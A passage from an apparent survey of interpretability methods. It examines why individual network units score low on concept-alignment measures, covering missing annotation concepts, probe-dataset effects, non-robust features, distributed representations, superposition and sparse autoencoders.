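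The guarantee covers only formulas that the algorithm can build by adding one concept at a time and using no concept twice. The algorithm cannot build "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)", however long a formula is allowed to be. The guarantee is also limited to the concepts on the list and the activation range under study.

La Rosa and Gilpin report that their algorithm slows down considerably on units with an IoU below 0.04, which they call uninterpretable. They see no interest in optimal formulas for such units, so they suggest running beam search first and refining only the units it finds interpretable. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it would leave out the units whose status a better search is most likely to change. It would exclude the unit with tables and sinks, which has an IoU of 0.036.

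### Polysemantic and unstructured units

An unstructured unit has no regular response to its inputs, while a polysemantic unit can respond regularly to several concepts. Both kinds can fall below the same cut-off, although their scores may be far apart. The unit that fires on dogs, staircases, lamps and boats scores 0.037 on each concept and 0.042 on all four joined by OR. A unit that fired on 0.5% of pixels at random would score about 0.004 on each concept and 0.005 on all four joined by OR. All of the polysemantic unit's mask lies on the four concepts, compared with 12% of the random unit's mask.

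A single score cannot separate the two kinds without such a baseline, because uninformative formulas can also score highly. Mu and Andreas tested a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero. One neuron had an IoU of 0.586, but its formula amounted to the first sentence containing a noun and the second not containing "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Most pairs of sentences fit this description, and Mu and Andreas listed the neuron as unclear. Another neuron, with an IoU of 0.123, had a much more specific formula, centred on the word "man" appearing in the first sentence and not the second.

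Untrained networks provide one baseline. If a trained unit's formula is the same kind found in untrained networks, the formula is poor evidence that the unit responds to something specific, whatever its score. This test is limited because some units in untrained networks do respond selectively to faces. A unit with a default label might also be tracking something that the list or the formula language cannot express. Mu and Andreas say that noise, errors by the neuron and concepts missing from Broden may account for the behaviour their formulas left unexplained, and they warn that a missing explanation does not prove that a model fails to encode a concept.

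### Does a list count as an interpretation?

Mu and Andreas reserve the word "meaningful" for units whose concepts belong together, and contrast these with polysemantic units. This is reasonable because somebody who recognises unit 106 as a detector of sports grounds can guess that it will respond to a cricket pitch, whether or not cricket pitches are on the list. Knowing that a unit responds to dogs, staircases, lamps and boats does not help them predict what else it will respond to. Such a unit's activation is also ambiguous. If the four concepts activate it equally often, somebody who sees only that it is firing has a one-in-four chance of guessing which of them is present.

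An accurate list of the things a unit responds to predicts when the unit will fire and can reveal mistakes that a single label would hide. Mu and Andreas found a unit that contributed to the prediction "clean room" and also detected ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed to "clean room". The same edit did not work on the other networks they tried, which suggests that the list described a peculiarity of this network.

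These positions differ less over the unit than over the meaning of "interpretation". A list that correctly predicts activity on new images shows that the unit responds regularly. It also shows that the unit matches a nameable concept only if "dog or staircase or lamp or boat" counts as one. Freiesleben's standard requires both use and communication. Anyone can communicate this concept, but it is hard to imagine who would use it outside the study of this unit.

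### Giving one unit several descriptions

Recent methods can describe a unit's behaviour with more than one label. Formulas that join concepts with OR treat them all alike, even if a unit responds much more strongly to some than to others. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes an alternative called Linear Explanations, which gives each concept a weight, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Other methods produce several descriptions in ordinary language.

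*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that gives each unit in a language model several descriptions. For each unit, PRISM collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of its activations and groups them by meaning into five clusters. A language model then reads the 20 most activating excerpts from each cluster and describes what they have in common. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, had earlier been automatically labeled "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

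The researchers tested each description by generating texts that fitted it and using AUC to compare the neuron's responses to these texts with its responses to ordinary control texts. On GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for an earlier method that gives one description per neuron. This comparison favours PRISM, because five attempts are more likely to include a good one. The best of five still reached 0.65 when the researchers assigned each neuron descriptions written for others, and 0.68 when they built the clusters from random sentences. The real descriptions scored higher than both controls, so they contain information about their neurons.

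The evidence that each neuron responds to several patterns is weaker. PRISM always makes five clusters, so it returns five descriptions even for a neuron that responds to only one pattern, and it relies on a separate score to show whether the descriptions are similar. The reported averages allow a rough check. On GPT-2 XL, all five descriptions averaged 0.65, so the four besides the best averaged 0.60. The corresponding figure for descriptions taken from other neurons is 0.49, so some neurons probably respond to more than one of the described patterns. On Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the best description averaged 0.71, but the other four averaged only about 0.47, no better than guessing.

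*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary from neuron to neuron. A language model drafts a broad explanation from the texts that activate a neuron most, splits it into separate conditions, and groups conditions with similar meanings. The system then rewrites each group's description several times, using the correlation between predicted and actual activations as feedback. Neurons had an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups in Llama 3.1 8B, but 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Liu and colleagues argue that single descriptions of polysemantic neurons become vague and predict activity poorly. However, their main experiment compares the full system with a version that also splits the explanation but skips the rewriting. The full system's correlation was about 0.05 to 0.10 higher, which shows that rewriting helps but not how much splitting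 contributes.

Another response to polysemanticity is to look for better units to describe than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites findings that these features are easier to interpret than neurons and closer to one concept each. In PRISM, however, the best descriptions averaged 0.57 and 0.54 on features from two sparse autoencoders, well below the figures for neurons, although the features came from different language models, so the comparison is not direct.

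## Concepts missing from the annotation set

A search that joins concepts into formulas can still use only the concepts in its annotation set. Broden, the annotation set used in network dissection, combines five older image collections and has 1,197 concepts in six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
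| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Scenes, objects and parts make up 93% of the entries.

Zhou and colleagues merged the original labels so that every concept corresponds to an English word. They combined synonyms, ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car". They also dropped labels with fewer than ten example images. For example, pixels labelled "left front cat leg" in one of the original collections count as "cat", "leg" and a colour in Broden.

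A formula can recombine "cat" and "leg" into "cat AND leg", but it cannot restore "left". If left legs made up half of all leg pixels, a perfect detector of left legs would score 0.5 for "leg" and be accepted under a label twice as broad as it should be. The six categories also leave out edge direction, the number of objects, posture, and relative position. Edges are a serious omission because, as Freiesleben notes, units in the early layers of image networks closely resemble the edge detectors that engineers used to design by hand.

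### Descriptions that people found and the search missed

Bau and colleagues compared their automatic labels with human descriptions of the units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The descriptions came from an earlier study, in which three raters looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and wrote short phrases for it. The researchers kept the most common phrase if the raters agreed, and otherwise the one with the highest confidence rating. The unit counted as interpretable if other raters then judged that phrase valid.

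For each interpretable unit, raters saw 15 images, with the regions that activated the unit most highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a given phrase described most of those regions. The human phrases and the automatic labels came in random order, and raters did not know which were which. In the results below, conv1 is the layer closest to the image.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrase rated descriptive | Automatic label rated descriptive |
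|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to the limits of the annotation set. They write that Broden's colours and textures are sufficient to match good interpretations for only a minority of the units in that layer. Zhou and colleagues' breakdown supports this for textures. Raters accepted 26% of the automatic labels for texture units in conv1 and only 39% in conv5, where they accepted 96% of the human phrases. For object units in conv5, they accepted 75% of the automatic labels. Broden has twelve times as many objects as textures, so it is much less likely to contain the right word for a texture.

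Colour labels also did badly in conv1, at 44%, although Broden includes the eleven colour names that people commonly use. Some of those units may have responded to something more specific than a colour, such as an edge between two colours. The search may also have chosen the wrong label because of the ceiling on IoU for common colours.

In some of the disagreements, the search seems to have picked a related label because the annotation set lacked the right one. Raters described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", but network dissection labelled it "crosswalk". A crosswalk has parallel lines, but someone relying on the label would not expect the unit to respond to window blinds.

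The table shows how often the best available label was a good one, not how often a unit's score passed the cut-off. The raters saw only the 15 patches that activated each unit most, and a phrase can fit all of them but fail on weaker responses. For example, one of Zhou and colleagues' random mixtures of units looked like a consistent head detector in its top images, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit for heads. The human phrases may therefore be less accurate than the ratings suggest. An automatic label chosen for its fit to the whole mask could also seem wrong to raters who saw only the top patches.

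### Labels that stand in for a missing concept

If a unit's concept is missing from the annotation set, the unit may still receive a label made up of things that often contain the pattern it detects. For example, Mu and Andreas identified a unit that detects vertical rails. Broden has no annotation for vertical rails, so the unit's formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

When a unit detects a pattern that has no label, its score depends on where that pattern occurs. Suppose vertical rails cover 0.5% of the pixels in a dataset and a unit fires on exactly those pixels. The unit would score 1 for a "rail" label, but the dataset doesn't have one. If a fifth of the rails are on fire escapes, and fire escapes cover 0.4% of the pixels, the unit scores 0.125 for "fire escape" and passes. If the rails are instead spread evenly over fifty kinds of object that each cover 0.4% of the pixels,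 the unit scores about 0.011 for each and fails, even though it detects rails just as precisely.

Mu and Andreas identified the rails by eye, but their description would be easy to test. The formula predicts that the unit will respond to a cradle with solid sides and not to a garden fence with upright bars. If the unit detects vertical rails, it should respond to the fence and not to the cradle.

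### One unit, two probe datasets

A concept can have a label and still be too rare in the probe dataset for a unit to match it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied network dissection twice to the same ResNet-18, which was trained to recognise scenes. They used a different part of Broden as the probe dataset each time, first ADE20k (19,733 images) and then Pascal (10,103 images). They compared the labels of 123 units that scored about 0.04 or more on both datasets.

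| Unit | Label and IoU on ADE20k | Label and IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 446 | pool table, 0.193 | TV, 0.086 |
| 9 | plant, 0.082 | potted plant, 0.194 |
| 239 | pool table, 0.069 | horse, 0.171 |
| 384 | washer, 0.043 | bicycle, 0.201 |
| 257 | tent, 0.042 | bus, 0.279 |

The paper's main text reports 60 units with very different labels (49%), while the supplement reports 69 (56%). The effect of changing the dataset is probably larger than either figure suggests, because the comparison leaves out units that passed the cut-off on one dataset and failed on the other.

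ADE20k includes the concept of a bus under the label "autobus", which two other units received. A missing concept therefore doesn't explain why unit 257 wasn't labeled as a bus unit on ADE20k. Network dissection labels each unit with its highest-scoring concept, so unit 257 scored at most 0.042 for "autobus" on ADE20k, compared with 0.279 for "bus" on Pascal.

A difference in how common buses are could explain this. The method sets each unit's threshold so that the unit fires on 0.5% of the probe dataset, whatever the dataset contains. Suppose a unit responds most strongly to buses. If buses cover 1% of the pixels, its whole mask can lie on buses, for a score of 0.5. If they cover only 0.01%, the score for "bus" cannot exceed 0.02, and weaker responses to other things fill the rest of the mask. If a tenth of the mask then falls on tents, which cover 0.3% of the pixels, the score for "tent"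 is about 0.067, and the same unit passes as a tent detector.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that some concepts are much more common in one dataset than in another. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. They also considered whether the units whose labels changed might be polysemantic, with each dataset revealing a different part of what the unit responds to. They rejected this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. In doing so, they treated a low score as proof that a unit does not respond to a concept. But a unit that responded strongly to both tents and buses could still score below 0.04 for one of them if the dataset contained too few examples of it.

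Another experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues suggests how much of a network's behaviour a probe dataset can capture. They reset the network's final layer and retrained it on each probe dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained layer matched only 75.7% of the predictions using ADE20k and 63.7% using Pascal, even though it had access to everything the earlier layers computed. They recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but admit that few datasets with concept labels exist.

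### Letting the user choose the concepts

Labelling pixels by hand is expensive, so researchers reuse the same few annotation sets. An *open-vocabulary segmentation model* avoids this work. This separate network takes an image and a list of names and assigns each pixel to the name that fits best, even if nobody labelled that concept in its training data. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used such models to make the concept masks, then searched for formulas of up to three concepts in the usual way.

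They first checked how much this reduced accuracy by comparing formulas from human annotations with formulas from the model's masks for 512 units of a scene classifier, using the same images and concept names. As in their earlier work, they divided each unit's activations into five ranges. The last column shows how many concepts the formulas shared.

| Activation range, lowest to highest | Mean IoU, human annotation | Mean IoU, model's masks | Concepts in common |
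|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The scores are nearly the same, with the model's masks scoring slightly higher in the upper ranges. But the labels agree less as activation rises, and almost half differ in the highest range. Two annotations of the same images can therefore give a unit similar scores but different meanings. Some differences are trivial, such as "CD player" in one formula and "video player" in the other. Others come from errors, such as the segmentation model marking vertical tanks as arcade machines. In other cases, the two formulas named different objects, but the images shared a visual pattern that the list did not name.

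The benefit is clearest for networks trained on specialised images. La Rosa and Gilpin tested a network that identifies bird species, for which they had no suitable human masks. When they probed it with ADE20k's everyday scenes, one of the best-matched concepts was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. That score is high for network dissection, but pool tables are irrelevant to the network's task. When they used bird photographs and a concept list that included bird species, colours and body parts, the mean IoU in the highest range rose from 0.052 to 0.077. In a study with 100 participants, the concepts' average relevance rating rose from 1.51 to 4.30 on a scale of 1 to 5.

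Users can also add a concept after looking at a unit's images. One unit of the scene classifier had an explanation about trade names and brand names, with an IoU of 0.093. La Rosa and Gilpin noticed that the unit seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, which ADE20k does not label. They added these concepts, ran the segmentation again and got a higher score. They argue that such additions cannot make an explanation less faithful, because the search discards any new concept that fits the unit worse than the old ones.

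This safeguard has two weaknesses. The segmentation model gives each pixel only one name within a group of concepts, so adding "shop" can take pixels away from "building" and change both scores. Also, a person who tries enough new names will find some that raise the score by chance. Checking the final explanation on images not used to choose it would solve the second problem.

The larger difficulty is that somebody must think of the right concept. The user noticed the shops because they were visible in the activated regions and had a familiar name. A less obvious pattern might never occur to anyone. Even if someone thought of it, the segmentation model would have to mark it correctly, and these models learn mainly to outline objects and regions. If a user entered "vertical rails", for example, the model might mark the entire fence. La Rosa and Gilpin say that visual patterns are still poorly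 supported and will need better segmentation models.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota et al., 2026) uses a language model to propose concepts. It starts with a few class names and measures how strongly a neuron responds to generated pictures of each. The language model uses these scores to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average response to them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also suggests a broader concept that covers the best three. One neuron was first labelled "pool table" but responded more strongly to weightlifting, and the broader concept suggested for it was physical exercise.

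Zaigrajew and colleagues report that on average 25% of the concepts they found, and in some cases up to 44%, were missing from the predefined vocabularies. They tested the descriptions on newly generated pictures, using AUC to compare the neuron's responses to these with its responses to control images. Their method, LINE, averaged 0.95 over six combinations of network and training data and beat three earlier methods on all six. This test favours a method that itself searches with generated pictures. A second test measured how well a neuron's activation on each image correlated with the image's similarity to the description. The correlations were below 0.1 for every method, and an earlier method did better than LINE on the two networks trained on scenes. A description can identify something that activates a neuron strongly and still account for little of its activity over ordinary images.

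### Useful features that people cannot see

A language model can propose only concepts it can put into words, and image networks may learn some patterns that words can't describe. The best-known evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these alterations often work because they change patterns that help networks recognise ordinary images.

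In their terms, a *feature* is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, written as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is *robust* if it remains useful when an adversary may add the most damaging change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$, such as all changes below a certain size:

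$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is *non-robust*. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that predicts the class, so it does not favor a dog's ears over an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see.

To test whether non-robust features are useful in their own right, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

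1. Take an image, such as a photograph of a dog, and pick a target class at random, such as "cat".
2. Change the image very slightly, so that an ordinary trained network classifies it as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Give the changed image the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

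The new network classified the ordinary photographs with good accuracy. Because the target classes were random, the visible content of the training images barely helped predict their labels, so the network must have learned from the small changes. What it learned also worked on unmodified photographs of cats, so those photographs must contain similar patterns.

This result is relevant to individual units because Ilyas and colleagues treat each activation in a network's second-to-last layer as a feature. A unit in that layer could help the network recognise cats without matching anything a person would think to label. The experiment shows that networks can use signals people cannot see. But it tested whole networks and did not identify any such unit, so it does not show that these signals explain any particular low alignment score.

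*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones. A small pattern that looks meaningless on its own may be connected to a visible pattern that people recognise. On this view, non-robust features may be easier to interpret than they appear in adversarial examples, although some could still be dataset artefacts with no connection to anything visible. A unit that responded to an entangled pattern might then partly match an ordinary concept.

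Some adversarial examples don't involve a useful feature, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged in 2019. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots of one particular set of weights. A tiny change that activates a unit is therefore weak evidence that the unit tracks something real in the data. To show that it does, the pattern must also help predict the class of ordinary images.

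### Whether a new name counts as a match

Researchers disagree about whether a regular pattern without a name counts as a concept. Barez and colleagues say that a concept "need not admit a natural human description", and they treat only some concepts as understandable to people. By their definition, a unit that tracks a nameless pattern represents a concept. If "concept" covers only properties that people can name, the same unit responds regularly but matches no concept. The disagreement is about terminology, but it can lead one author to call a unit "uninterpretable" and another to call what it tracks an "undiscovered concept".

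A concept without a name may also get one later. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes machine concepts that people could learn, with effort or a good translation, from "alien concepts" that they could not. It describes the hope behind interpretability research as a conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to a network's behaviour. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes coining words for machine concepts, and stresses that people should be able to reuse these words and combine them with ordinary language. One example is a word for what a model treats as a "good" answer, which may differ from what people mean by "good".

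If somebody studies a low-scoring unit, notices a pattern and invents a word for it, the original score is still correct, because it covered only the concepts on the list at the time. Whether the new word disproves the stronger claim that the unit matches *no nameable concept* depends on what people can do with the word. If "blick" just means "whatever activates unit 257", its IoU with that unit is 1 by definition, and every unit could have a word like this, even one whose activations were random.

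Freiesleben offers a better standard, on which having learned a concept includes being able to judge fairly competently whether it applies to something. People who have learned the new word should therefore be able to label new images without seeing the unit's activations, and largely agree with one another. If the unit's activity matches their labels, the unit has a nameable concept that the original list lacked. "Vertical rails" would be an easy case, since the words already exist and only the annotation is missing.

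Non-robust features are a harder case because people can't see them in an image, but they may still count as concepts. People use the concept "radioactive" even though they need an instrument to tell whether it applies. If a simple calculation on the pixels or a separately trained network could detect the pattern, people could use a name for it in the same way. If the only way to detect it were to read the unit's own activation, the name would add nothing to the unit's identifying number.

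## Information spread across many units

A unit can score low even when the annotation set contains every concept the network represents, because the network may store each concept as a pattern over many units (a *distributed representation*). To read such a concept, researchers need a *direction*, which is a weighted sum of the activations of a layer's units. A direction can match a concept perfectly even when each of its units matches poorly.

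### A layer in which no unit matches anything

A layer might represent two independent features, $a$ and $b$, with equal variance, using two units that compute $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Each unit responds to both features, so neither isolates one. But both features can be recovered exactly, because adding the two units and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives $a$, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives $b$. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case as a 45-degree rotation and notes that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system.

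With more units, the individual matches can be much weaker. A *Hadamard matrix* is a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The 4 by 4 version is

$$\begin{pmatrix} + & + & + & + \\ + & - & + & - \\ + & + & - & - \\ + & - & - & + \end{pmatrix}$$

As an illustration, suppose a layer of 64 units carries 64 independent features, each with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $H$ be a 64 by 64 Hadamard matrix, and let the units be

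$$u = \tfrac{1}{8} H f$$

where $f$ lists the values of the features. Each unit adds up all 64 features with weights of +1/8 or −1/8. Its variance is $64 \times \sigma^2/64 = \sigma^2$, and its covariance with any one feature is $\pm\sigma^2/8$. The correlation between any unit and any feature is therefore

$$\frac{\pm\sigma^2/8}{\sigma \cdot \sigma} = \pm 0.125$$

Each unit accounts for only 1/64 of each feature's variance, or about 1.6%, and it matches no feature better than any other. However, $H^\top H$ equals 64 times the identity matrix, so

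$$f = \tfrac{1}{8} H^\top u$$

recovers all 64 features exactly.

Every unit in this layer could also have a low IoU with every concept. Suppose each feature is a concept present in one input out of a thousand, and a unit fires whenever its value is above zero. A unit with 32 plus signs fires on about 3% of inputs, because any of 32 concepts can activate it. Its IoU is about 0.03 for each of those concepts and close to 0 for the other 32, which push it below zero.

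The correlations are weak but well above chance. Over 10,000 inputs, a unit unrelated to a feature would usually have a correlation within 0.02 of zero. A researcher who looked only at the unit's best score would see a poor match, but comparing all its scores with chance would show that it is related to all 64 features.

The example leaves out the nonlinear step that most real layers apply to each unit separately. A ReLU would set the negative values to zero, so the inverse matrix would no longer recover the features exactly. Training may therefore favour some sets of axes over others.

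### Rotating a real layer

Bau and colleagues tested whether individual units match concepts more often than other directions in a layer do. Most directions may match some concept, in which case units are no different from other directions. Or matches may be unusual, and training may align units with concepts. An earlier study had found no difference between individual units and random combinations of them, so Zhou and colleagues take that as their default assumption.

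The researchers took the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and applied a random rotation $Q$. Each new unit was a random mixture of all 256 old ones. If the lower layers compute $f(x)$ and the upper layers compute $g$, then upper layers that first undo the rotation produce exactly the same output:

$$g(Q^\top Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The rotated layer can therefore distinguish the same images as before, but it matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The number of matched concepts also fell when the researchers repeated the full rotation ten times on two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects.

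They also checked that a network could learn from the rotated layer. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3%, reset the upper layers and retrained them. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it.

A layer can thus lose most of its matches without losing information. But the drop also shows that the number of matches does measure something about a layer's axes. If every direction matched concepts equally well, the rotation would have changed which concepts had a match but not how many. (The 80% refers to distinct concepts, and several units can share a concept, so it is not the share of units that stopped matching.)

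Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues trained one AlexNet with batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training. It reached 50.5% accuracy, against about 50.0% for the standard version, but had markedly fewer detectors. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. Someone who compared the two networks only by their detectors would wrongly conclude that the one with batch normalization had learned less.

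The mixture of units from this rotated layer looked like a head detector in its top images, but its low score showed that it matched heads less well over the whole dataset. Such misleading impressions are common. Shi and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found coherent patterns in the top examples of random directions about as often as in those of trained neurons. IoU over the whole dataset is a good check on top images because it also counts the heads that the unit missed.

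Results from random directions may not hold for carefully chosen ones. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) searched image networks with an automated measure of interpretability and found directions that scored higher than individual units.

### Learning which units to combine

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learned a separate combination of units for each concept in Broden. They worked mainly with an AlexNet trained to recognise objects. For the 682 concepts with suitable pixel labels, the procedure was as follows:

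1. Set each unit's threshold so that it fires at 0.5% of positions, as in network dissection. Mark the positions where it fires with 1 and all others with 0.
2. Give each unit a weight, and add up the weighted marks of all units in the layer. Pixels where the sum is positive form the mask.
3. Adjust the weights on training images until the mask fits the concept's labels as well as possible.
4. Compute the mask's IoU on images held back from training.

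For comparison, they chose the single unit with the highest IoU on the training images and scored it on the same held-out images. Both scores used only images that contained the concept, so firing on other images did not lower the score of a unit or a combination.

A separate classification task avoided this weakness. In this task, the learned combination used each unit's average activation to predict whether the concept appeared anywhere in an image, and half the test images contained the concept. The table shows the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

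| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Deciding whether it is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Most of the exceptions probably reflect a lack of training data rather than concepts that belong to one unit. In conv5, 103 of the 133 failures on the classification task involved concepts with at most 20 training images. On the pixel task, combinations also did badly on very small objects.

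For colours, combinations scored up to four times as high as single units. Part of this gain may arise because IoU has a ceiling for common colours, and a combination can raise it by joining the masks of many units. In conv5, scores on the pixel task peaked with 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours, which is consistent with colours needing the extra area. The ceiling can't explain the results on the classification task, which used no masks.

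Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often each unit was the best match for a concept. In conv1, about 15% of the units were the best match for at least 20 concepts each on the pixel task. One conv5 unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Many units were never the best match for any concept, and Fong and Vedaldi suggest that these are probably not involved in detecting highly discriminative features. That conclusion seems too strong given their own results, because a unit could be the second-best match for fifty concepts, and contribute to all fifty combinations, without being the best match for any of them.

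Still, for 82% of concepts in conv5, units with a higher individual IoU tended to receive larger positive weights in the combinations. Combining units improved scores five- to sixfold in networks trained without human labels, for example to track objects in video, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained on labels. Fong and Vedaldi take this to mean that networks trained without labels spread Broden's concepts over more units. This spread may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues had found relatively few object detectors in such networks.

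A successful combination of units shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed that, for every pair of input features, one can work out from a suitable random one-layer network whether both are present, even though nobody trained the network to compute this.

### More features than units

The 64-unit layer has as many features as units. Superposition, in which features outnumber units, is harder to undo because the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. Reading one feature then picks up some of the others, which researchers call *interference*. A network can tolerate this if features are rare enough that few are present at once.

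Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a single unit that stores two features. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (0), and the unit computes

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

If $h$ is 1, only $f_1$ is present, and if it is −1, only $f_2$ is. This reading fails only when both are present, because they cancel and $h$ is 0, as it is when neither is present. With $p = 0.01$, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, and a decoder that uses a ReLU explains about 99% of each feature's variance. A *linear probe*, which can only multiply the unit's value by a weight and add a constant, explains exactly half, however rare the features are. A low score for a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

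Superposition and ordinary rotation both make units polysemantic. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes to the polysemantic units found in trained networks.

### What sparse autoencoders recover

A probe can test only for concepts that somebody has labelled. To search for directions without using labels, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder. It learns to approximate a layer's activations as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature, with only a few features active on each input. If the network combines only a few directions at a time, the autoencoder may find them.

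An autoencoder can explain much of the variance in activations without finding the directions that produced them. Shi and colleagues report a test by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained autoencoders with 3,200 features on them. When all directions were equally common, two types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. When some directions were much more common than others, the same types explained 71% of the variance and found 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. Results varied greatly with the autoencoder's design. Another type found 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common, so these percentages do not give a general recovery rate.

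Chess gives a more realistic test in which every property of the board is known. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a network that predicts chess moves. Single features matched board properties with a score of 0.48, against 0.98 for linear probes trained on labels. On a network with random weights, the autoencoders' features scored only 0.11. The autoencoders therefore captured real information about the board but missed much of what the probes captured.

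A convincing description also doesn't show that an autoencoder has found one of the network's own directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained some autoencoders with parts fixed at their random starting values or allowed to change only slightly. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on a measure of how well a feature's written description predicts its activity, while fully trained ones scored 0.90.

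Researchers use the term *dark matter* for the activity that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) studied it in the language model Gemma-2-9b. Autoencoders trained on general text missed a good deal of structure that a linear map could predict from the activations, so a better autoencoder might have captured it. Autoencoders trained only on clinical text left less dark matter on such text, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. Part of the dark matter thus seems to consist of directions that the autoencoder lacked the capacity to represent, and part may not consist of directions.

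How much an autoencoder fails to capture also depends on the kind of input. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) applied autoencoders to the image and text halves of SigLIP 2. In a typical comparison, the leftover error was about 50% larger for images than for text. The absence of a feature from an autoencoder is therefore no better proof that the model lacks a concept than a low score for a unit is.

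### Whether units are better than their reputation

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that individual neurons were a poor basis for explaining language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong values from the MLP blocks, which are among a language model's main components. An MLP block expands its input into a large set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result into a smaller output. Earlier work compared autoencoder features with the compressed output, while Arora and colleagues used the neurons before compression. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, these neurons form a *privileged basis*, which means that the architecture encourages features to line up with individual units.

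They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on this choice, kept the most influential and fixed all others at their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. With the best ranking method, neurons did as well as the same number of autoencoder features, and the task took about a hundredth as many neurons as parts of the compressed outputs.

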